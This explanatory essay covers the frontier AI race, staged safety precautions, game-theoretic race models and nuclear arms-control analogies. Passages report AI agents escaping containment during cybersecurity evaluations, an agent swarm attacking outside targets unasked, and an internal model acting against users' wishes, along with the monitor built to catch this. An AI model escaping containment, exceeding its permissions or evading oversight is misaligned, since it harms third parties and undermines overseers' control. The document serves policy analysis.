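# Managing an AI race with staged safety precautions, and the comparison with nuclear arms control

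## The companies, the states and the terms of the debate

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models among the most capable yet built. In late 2026 the American frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek is one of their Chinese rivals. These companies compete to build and release stronger models, while the United States and China compete to lead in the technology. Many people inside and outside the industry think the models could do great harm if developers move too fast. Some of them would add precautions in stages as models grow stronger, while others want the race itself to slow down or stop. Both camps look for lessons in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their nuclear weapons but continued to compete.

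California wrote a more exact definition of a frontier developer into SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators first set this revenue threshold at $100 million, then raised it to address opponents' concerns. Computation is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation, so a dangerous model could in principle fall below the computation threshold.

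### Two linked races

The companies race one another for customers, investors and technical leads. Any of them could in theory slow down tomorrow, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, but competition has driven much of the recent progress, and the White House has encouraged that competition for fear of losing the American edge over China. That fear comes from the race between states. The main title of the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is "Winning the Race".

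The race between companies and the race between states intensify each other. Governments mostly get their most advanced AI from private companies, so a company's lead becomes a national asset, and a government that worries about a foreign rival has a reason not to hold its own companies back. But a measure that eases one race can fail to affect the other. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact under which the industry polices itself, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". No Chinese developer signed it. Three days earlier, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had reported that China and the United States would open a dialogue on AI and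 a communication channel for AI incidents. That arrangement may help the two governments in a crisis, but it gives companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic no reason to slow their race with each other.

The two races also differ in who can enforce a rule. Companies in one country live under a common government, which can require the same precaution of all of them and so remove the advantage of skipping it. No such authority stands above the United States and China. Any limit between them has to be one that each finds worth keeping and can see the other keep. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, divides his own proposals along this line. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats coordination among companies in democratic countries as one step and coordination with authoritarian governments as another. Even the step among companies needs government help, he writes, because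 some forms of coordination are legally difficult. (Competition law is wary of rivals who agree to hold back a product.)

Measures that ease the race between companies can make the race between states harder to manage. If only American companies slow down, Chinese developers gain time to catch up. Amodei therefore wants both talks with China and continued American export controls on advanced chips.

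### What makes a race an arms race

In the study of war, an arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their forces against each other at an unusual rate. A common explanation is the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so it arms too. Both states end up spending more without becoming safer.

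Whether AI fits the term "arms race" depends on what one measures. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, wrote that "there is no AI arms race". Scharre used a test from a scholar named Wallace, who looked at growth in defence spending. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. A state that only modernises its forces with a new technology does not meet this standard, even if it does so with a rival in mind. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and called the contest with China an "adoption competition", meaning that the advantage goes to whichever military learns to use the technology well.

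This is a good argument against using the phrase "arms race" carelessly. It applies less to the wider contest, because private companies do most of the frontier work and defence budgets do not include their spending. Scharre also thought the phrase itself was dangerous, because competitors who believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, whether or not they are in one.

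When people speak of an arms race among companies, they mean that position matters more than absolute progress, that each company's acceleration gives the others a reason to accelerate, and that all of them might prefer to go slower if they could trust the others to do the same. The comparison leaves out the military threat. OpenAI does not fear that Google will attack it, and a company that falls behind loses money and staff, whereas a state might lose a war. Competition among companies also brings ordinary benefits that a missile race does not, such as cheaper and better products. But many of the people a company's haste could harm are outsiders who never chose to take part.

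### Deployment and the two meanings of "staged"

Public deployment is the release of a model to users outside the company that built it. Internal deployment is the use of the model inside the company, for example to write software or run experiments, and it can begin long before the public hears of the model.

Staged precautions are safeguards that tighten step by step as a model becomes more capable or reaches more users. The term covers two practices that are easy to confuse. In one, called staged release, the developer gives access first to its own staff, then to chosen testers, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone. The model may stay the same throughout. The developer learns from each group, and a fault that shows up early harms fewer people.

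The other practice ties safeguards to capability. A developer names a threshold in advance, tests each new model against it, and adds protections once a model crosses it. This is called an if-then commitment. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, it will put filters on the model's answers and strong protection against theft in place before work continues. SB 53 builds on this second practice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) summary, large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the measures they take against that risk. They must also describe how they assess those measures when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

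A developer could release a model slowly without adding safeguards along the way, or release it to everyone on one day with much stronger protections. A staged release does nothing about danger that arises before anyone outside the company gets access. Capability thresholds can cover that period, but only if the tests detect the dangerous ability and the company acts on the result.

### The harms at issue, and why internal use counts

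Two kinds of harm dominate the debate. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a model to do damage, above all to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon they would otherwise lack the expertise to make. Loss of control means AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or shut them down.

California's frontier AI law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The causes it lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Miles Brundage describes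 further dangers from rivalry between states in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). One is a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate faster than people can step in. Another is a war started by one state to stop another's AI programme.

Events in 2026 suggest that a model can do harm before its release. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, writes in *Sovereign Agents* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using a computer much as a person would.) In the OpenAI case, by Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked outside targets without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was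 minimal, but the agents reached other people's systems without a public release. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model and may remove its safeguards.

Internal use carries another risk because developers now use their models to help build stronger ones. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do the research better. The loop worries people because each generation could arrive faster than the last. If one generation took twelve months to build and each generation halved the time needed for the next, the later ones would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and any number of generations would fit inside two years. Real research may well not behave like this, because experiments still take time and chips, and the remaining problems may get harder. But if anything close to it happened,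 most of the dangerous change would take place inside the companies, between one public release and the next. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing role in building its successors.

SB 53 gives outsiders a partial view of this work. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risk from internal use in their published frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that they may redact trade secrets and security details. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the bill digest at CalMatters.

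### The vocabulary of arms control

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making an attack look worse than holding back. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes denial, which convinces the adversary that an attack would fail, from punishment, which threatens retaliation too damaging to risk. Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on punishment. In an AI race, the feared attack may be covert sabotage of a rival's data centres, and a state cannot credibly threaten to punish sabotage it cannot trace.

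Arms control agreements limit the weapons that rivals build, test or deploy. The parties remain rivals, and each keeps enough strength to feel secure. ABC News quotes Amodei's comparison with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with its deterrent. An equivalent for AI might ban particular uses or limit how quickly models improve.

Non-proliferation aims to stop a weapon from spreading to those who do not have it, while letting the states that already have it keep it. For AI, this might mean containing dangerous knowledge that a model can give its users, or securing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy and run. Brundage argues that the United States and China both have an interest in stopping smaller states and non-state groups from stealing weights, even while the two countries spy on each other.

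Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is harder to verify because its owner can copy it, hide it or disclose only part of it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think verification is nearly impossible for AI, since an inspector who saw enough to confirm compliance would also see military and commercial secrets. Brundage is more hopeful. Frontier training still depends on large stocks of specialised chips and on data centres that are hard to hide, which gives inspectors somewhere to start.

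Parity is rough equality of strength between rivals. It can make limits easier to accept, because an equal cap does not lock either side into second place, but it can also tempt both sides to race for a narrow lead. People disagree about how close the United States and China are, and about whether American policy can maintain a gap between them. Vaynman and Volpe judged in 2025 that export controls would not prevent a drift towards rough parity. Amodei wants to keep the controls to preserve a lead.

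Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability. Examples include hotlines, reciprocal visits to laboratories and advance notice of a major model release. Another is the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that agreement along with a plan to speed up work on military crisis communications.

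### Four positions

One position is to raise safeguards in stages. Development continues at whatever speed competition produces, provided that each stronger model has stronger protections. Another position, which several industry leaders called for in September 2026, is to slow down together. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports pacing and rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants the race to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near a precipice, for whom slowing down is not enough.

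The remaining position is to press on with development. The White House puts American leadership first and leaves safety to the companies. Sarah Kreps, in her volume with colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work), because rivals who cannot judge each other's progress may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. But her argument also depends on rivals being able to see the progress, so it gives little support to racing ahead in secret.

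The positions overlap in practice. Amodei signed the White House accord and also wants staged testing written into law. The disagreements are mainly over a few questions of fact. If safeguards can keep up with capability, and companies will honour them even when a competitor does not, there is much less need to slow anyone down. If either condition fails, the case for slowing down depends on what the extra time would achieve. Amodei believes that one or two more years of work on today's models could greatly reduce the danger, while Häggström does not expect a slower approach to the same dangerous point to do so. Both also need to address whether the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a limit, and whether either would accept one, since the case for pressing on depends most heavily on this question.

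## Why competing developers release early

Documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing show how much a frontier developer now depends on the success of its next model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarterly growth fell from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power bought on short contracts, at much higher prices than it pays on long ones. It has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

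A developer has to grow even as prices fall. Cheaper new model versions and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. New models also arrive quickly. Google released four in the seven weeks to mid-November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A developer that spends two extra months testing a finished model may find a rival's better or cheaper one already on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

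Investors add to the pressure to release early. According to Basu, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in its leaked prospectus, while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay spares OpenAI scrutiny from public shareholders for a while, but private investors also expect growth, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at the time, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

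Some of the pressure to release early comes from government. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match people's.

These figures and statements show that developers have a reason to hurry, but not how strong it is. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it still made a profit excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, so a month's delay would hardly ruin it. Researchers have tried to estimate how strong the reason to hurry is with mathematical models of a race. The models are simple and are mainly useful for showing which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

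### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

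A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the stronger team's lead Δ. Suppose the leader picks a safety level *s* and the other team responds. The other team can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, because the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*. Or it can cut its own precautions until it edges ahead. Since it starts Δ behind, it has to go just below *s* − Δ, and because its own safe victory is worth 1, its expected payoff is then almost exactly *s* − Δ. Cutting corners pays if

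*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader would like as much safety as it can have and still win. It therefore goes up to that limit and no further:

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Letting the leader move first just makes the steps easier to follow.

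With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5 and the probability is 50 percent. When enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can choose complete safety. The weaker team never wins in any of these cases, but in the first two the leader cuts corners because the weaker team might.

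At an enmity of 0.4, both teams would gain from an agreement to be completely safe. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the other team's from 0.3 to 0.6. But once the leader had adopted complete safety, the other team could lower its own safety to just under 0.8 and win, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. Unless something holds the other team to the agreement, the leader has good reason not to trust it.

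Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what they know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
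| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams can reduce the danger, since only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

Knowing rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because teams that discover they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut corners. This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes that rule so that a small lead only improves the odds. In that model, states that learn they are close take more risks, while states that learn they are far apart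 compete less. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead nearly settles the race. Since AI research involves a good deal of luck, the later result seems the better guide for most of the race.

### When safer technology invites riskier conduct

In Armstrong's model, each team makes one choice and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states that choose repeatedly. In each period, a state may deploy the strongest version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Its knowledge of the technology grows by chance through three levels, and at the highest it can deploy without danger. Deploying a stronger version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival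 as well.

This set-up allows for risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it less carefully. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and a state that deploys its strongest version has a 21 percent chance of causing disaster on each attempt. Both states can then reach an equilibrium in which they wait while one is behind, and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If engineers reduce the risk to 16 percent, the only equilibrium is for both states to deploy the strongest version they have at every stage. Each such deployment is safer than before, but the states make so many more of them that the total danger rises. Further safety work then reduces the total danger, because the states are already deploying their strongest versions at every stage and cannot become less cautious.

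One caveat to the example is that a state in this model chooses among a few fixed versions, so a small change in risk can switch it from one to another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model of competing companies, where the choice is a matter of degree, and finds a milder form of the same effect. When safety research became 25 percent more productive, the probability of disaster at the old speed fell from 75 to 63 percent, but the companies then sped up, which raised it to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. On those figures, a developer that adds safeguards can expect to keep most of the benefit.

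The GovAI model also complicates the idea that a large lead makes a race safe. In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead always helps because the weaker team never gets to gamble. In the GovAI model, it can gamble in every period. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level can be careful. The dangerous rival is slightly behind, strongly dislikes losing, and has technology good enough to win if it takes a chance. This is another reason the size of the American lead over China matters. Lower enmity, by contrast, never makes things worse in the model, and Stafford and colleagues suggest that building trust may do more good than widening or narrowing a gap.

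### What makes companies race so fast

A company that causes a catastrophe would presumably suffer from it too, but in Gan's model this doesn't slow the company down enough, for two separate reasons. Each company counts only its own share of the loss, although its haste endangers every company. It can also take business from the others by releasing early.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a company to accept one more month of delay. With *N* companies, the hurdle is

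*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience for future income. κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three companies, with *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, impatience and the harm to others that a company doesn't count add 0.75 percentage points to the hurdle, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5. The hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. If the three companies chose a common speed, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent, because no company could gain on another.

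In Gan's main scenario, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms top human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. If the companies still chose separately but the prize no longer depended on speed, they would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe.

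The 18 months and the 75 percent come from an illustrative scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ at the value that makes the companies race at that speed, so these figures should not be read as forecasts. The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. If the first step is to make each company count all the harm its own work adds, with the contest still in place, the risk falls to 33 percent. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, though neither the contest nor the uncounted harm produces the full race alone.

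In this model too, adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. It also identifies a market size above which companies keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain how executives can sincerely warn about a technology while spending billions to build it, and why some ask for regulation that would also bind their rivals.

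Models of the race between states differ on where self-interest leads. RAND, an American research organisation, built one that weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived dangers. Its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. In that model, the advantage from racing against a rival who has paused is (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the racer's remaining level of safety and σ is uncertainty about the technology. The harder it is to predict who will succeed, the less a country gains by being reckless. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how decisive governments think a lead would be and how much they fear a disaster.

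### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to be cautious or to rush. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better, and the values are illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B is cautious, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by being cautious. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being cautious. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B. They therefore both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been cautious.

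Better information about B's plans would not make A cautious. Let *p* be the probability that B will be cautious. A expects 3*p* from caution and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from rushing. Rushing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, even if A is certain that B will keep its word. But if a regulator imposes a fine of more than 1 on any developer that rushes, caution becomes A's better choice whatever B does.

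With different payoffs, a developer who rushes ahead of a cautious rival would do worse than if both had been careful, perhaps because the added danger outweighs the extra sales.

| Assurance game | B is cautious | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to rush if B rushes, but now prefers caution if B is cautious. If *p* is the probability that B is cautious, A expects 4*p* from caution and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, from rushing, so caution is better once *p* is above one half. Neither developer needs the threat of a fine to be cautious, but each needs good enough evidence that the other is being careful, and must know that the other has such evidence about it. Without that, both can keep rushing even though both wish they weren't.

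The frontier developers' public statements suggest that they are playing an assurance game, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same things, because they would also like their rivals to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all voiced support after Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development.

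Fudenberg and Koh offer a more principled answer, which depends on how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, they race. When it is high, racing cannot be sustained in equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, as in the assurance game.

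The boundaries of the middle range depend on how quickly profits grow. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full-speed development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The range runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. In one example, *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, so the range is 0.5 to 1 on the paper's measure of danger. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain and is a reason to worry less about risk compensation.

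Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more by racing than by slowing down together, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof from an inspector that each firm was being careful would not change their behavior. The losses fall on people outside the firms, and in the model the firms ignore those losses. Only an outside rule or penalty would make the firms take them into account.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider secrecy, in a case where each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model publicly. The longer the delay between internal development and deployment, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if that delay stays below a certain length. If the delay is longer, both firms would still prefer mutual restraint, but each gains by secretly breaking it, so the assurance game becomes something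 close to a prisoner's dilemma. Reports on internal models might therefore matter as much as reports on released ones.

There is a little evidence from people playing such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices added to a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that individual risk preferences would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done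 so.

That fits the assurance game, in which people match what they expect from the other side. The finding in the paper's title has weaker support. The effect of race position was only just statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first-round choice. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the race models concern dangers that everyone shares.

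### How far the assumptions hold

Armstrong's model assumes that one winner gets everything, unlike the market of late 2026, in which Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year while investors consider putting tens of billions more into OpenAI. Gan's model allows for this by letting a head start improve a company's odds without guaranteeing that it wins. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. If a head start counted for half as much, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. The assumption of a single winner becomes more plausible if recursive self-improvement happens, because a company with slightly better AI could then use it to pull further ahead. The strength of the race therefore depends partly on whether recursive self-improvement will happen, which is an unsettled technical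 question, and the companies' beliefs about it may matter as much as the answer.

The rivals are also more alike in the models than in reality. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race between the United States and China with two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Its stated limitations include leaving out private companies and smaller states, and not allowing players to learn faster by investing more in safety research.

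A more serious objection is that safety is not purely a cost. Businesses want AI agents that follow instructions and leave other people's computers alone. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "Safety is how trust is earned", he was making a commercial argument. Armstrong's formula can include it with a small change. Suppose customers' willingness to pay for dependable products makes up a fraction *k* of the ground that a team loses by being careful. The leader's safety level becomes

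*s* = min(1, Δ/((1 − *k*)*e*)).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, a *k* of 0.5 raises safety from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. If *k* reaches 0.8, the leader can be completely safe.

However, customers can only reward what they notice and care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many of the possible harms fall on third parties, such as victims of fake intimate images, who cannot take their business elsewhere. *k* is therefore probably high for everyday reliability and close to zero for the prevention of rare catastrophes. A bank choosing between two models can check which one makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but it cannot easily find out whether either would help a stranger build a weapon, and it has little reason to pay more for one that wouldn't.

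## The case for raising safeguards in step with capability

Customers will not pay much for protection against rare catastrophes, so a developer needs another reason to provide it. Supporters of staged precautions favor if-then commitments, which bind a developer before a dangerous ability appears. They think safeguards can keep up with the race, and that a careful company near the front can lead others to adopt similar safeguards.

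In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, OpenAI recommended much the same approach, asking governments to agree on basic safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. The document also supports pacing, but the argument for staged safeguards is easier to judge on its own.

### The premises

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, which relate a model's general ability to the computation that goes into it. If each model is only somewhat stronger than the last, developers can study a mildly dangerous model before anyone has a very dangerous one.

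Anthropic relied on this gradual growth in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It wanted its tests to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much computation to reach a dangerous ability. If effective computation (computation adjusted for better training methods) grew tenfold a year, that margin would last about nine months. At a hundredfold a year, it would last less than five. In October 2024, according to its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic 2026), the company admitted that it could not predict such margins with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly, but that it might need numerical predictions later.

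Supporters also expect real use to reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. In iterative deployment, a company releases a model, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one. Testers can't try all the millions of situations that users bring, and an agent that works for hours may end up in one that nobody planned for. OpenAI found such faults when its staff tried a model for long tasks inside the company and it took actions against its users' wishes. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work instead of one action at a time, and that can pause a session and alert the user. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. This is good evidence that the repair worked on known faults, but weaker evidence that it will work on new ones.

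A third premise is that developers can specify safeguards before they need them. In October 2024, Anthropic described the protections it planned for models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would control who got access and under what conditions. Classifiers, programs that screen text for dangerous content, would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time. A model that is cheap to run would also scan conversations more slowly and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. A response team would quickly block any trick that got past these protections. Anthropic activated the protections in May 2025, about seven months later.

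The policy was less successful for later levels. In a review, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left them largely undefined because it could not tell what protections models several generations away would need. Some protections are easy to identify, but no company can provide them alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, according to which the highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies.

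Legislators can also write rules too early. Amodei argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important risks, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic therefore first supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and safety procedures. Amodei now wants binding rules modelled on aviation, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block a release. This sequence makes sense, but it leaves legislators limited time to act, because they need to wait until a danger is clear enough to describe and then finish the rule before models can cause it.

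The last premise is that a careful developer can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. If a leading company protects its models and still sells them, rivals can no longer say the protection is unaffordable, and legislators have a working example to copy. This works only if the company stays near the front, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for competing.

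There is some evidence for this premise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies later added classifiers against biological weapons. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Governments were also asking companies for such documents, notably around the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, so Anthropic's example was only one cause. A company can also copy a framework without matching the protections behind it. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better than its own and costs about the same. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same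 promise.

### From threshold to decision

Anthropic's 2023 policy introduced a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. If a model became capable enough, for example in biology, Anthropic had to adopt the stricter ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

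Making the promise in advance lets executives settle what they will do before they have a finished model and impatient customers, and lets engineers know what they have to build before the next launch. Anthropic says the policy did lead it to develop stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment can also win support from people who disagree about the risks. Someone who doubts that models will ever help to make weapons can agree to an expensive safeguard that applies only if they do, because on that view the company will never need it.

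OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different names for similar systems. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the safety argument for it before release. For some levels concerned with AI research, it also does so before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

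OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how such a commitment works in practice. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the model might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After gathering more evidence and running further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, on September 1, that Astra did meet the threshold. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

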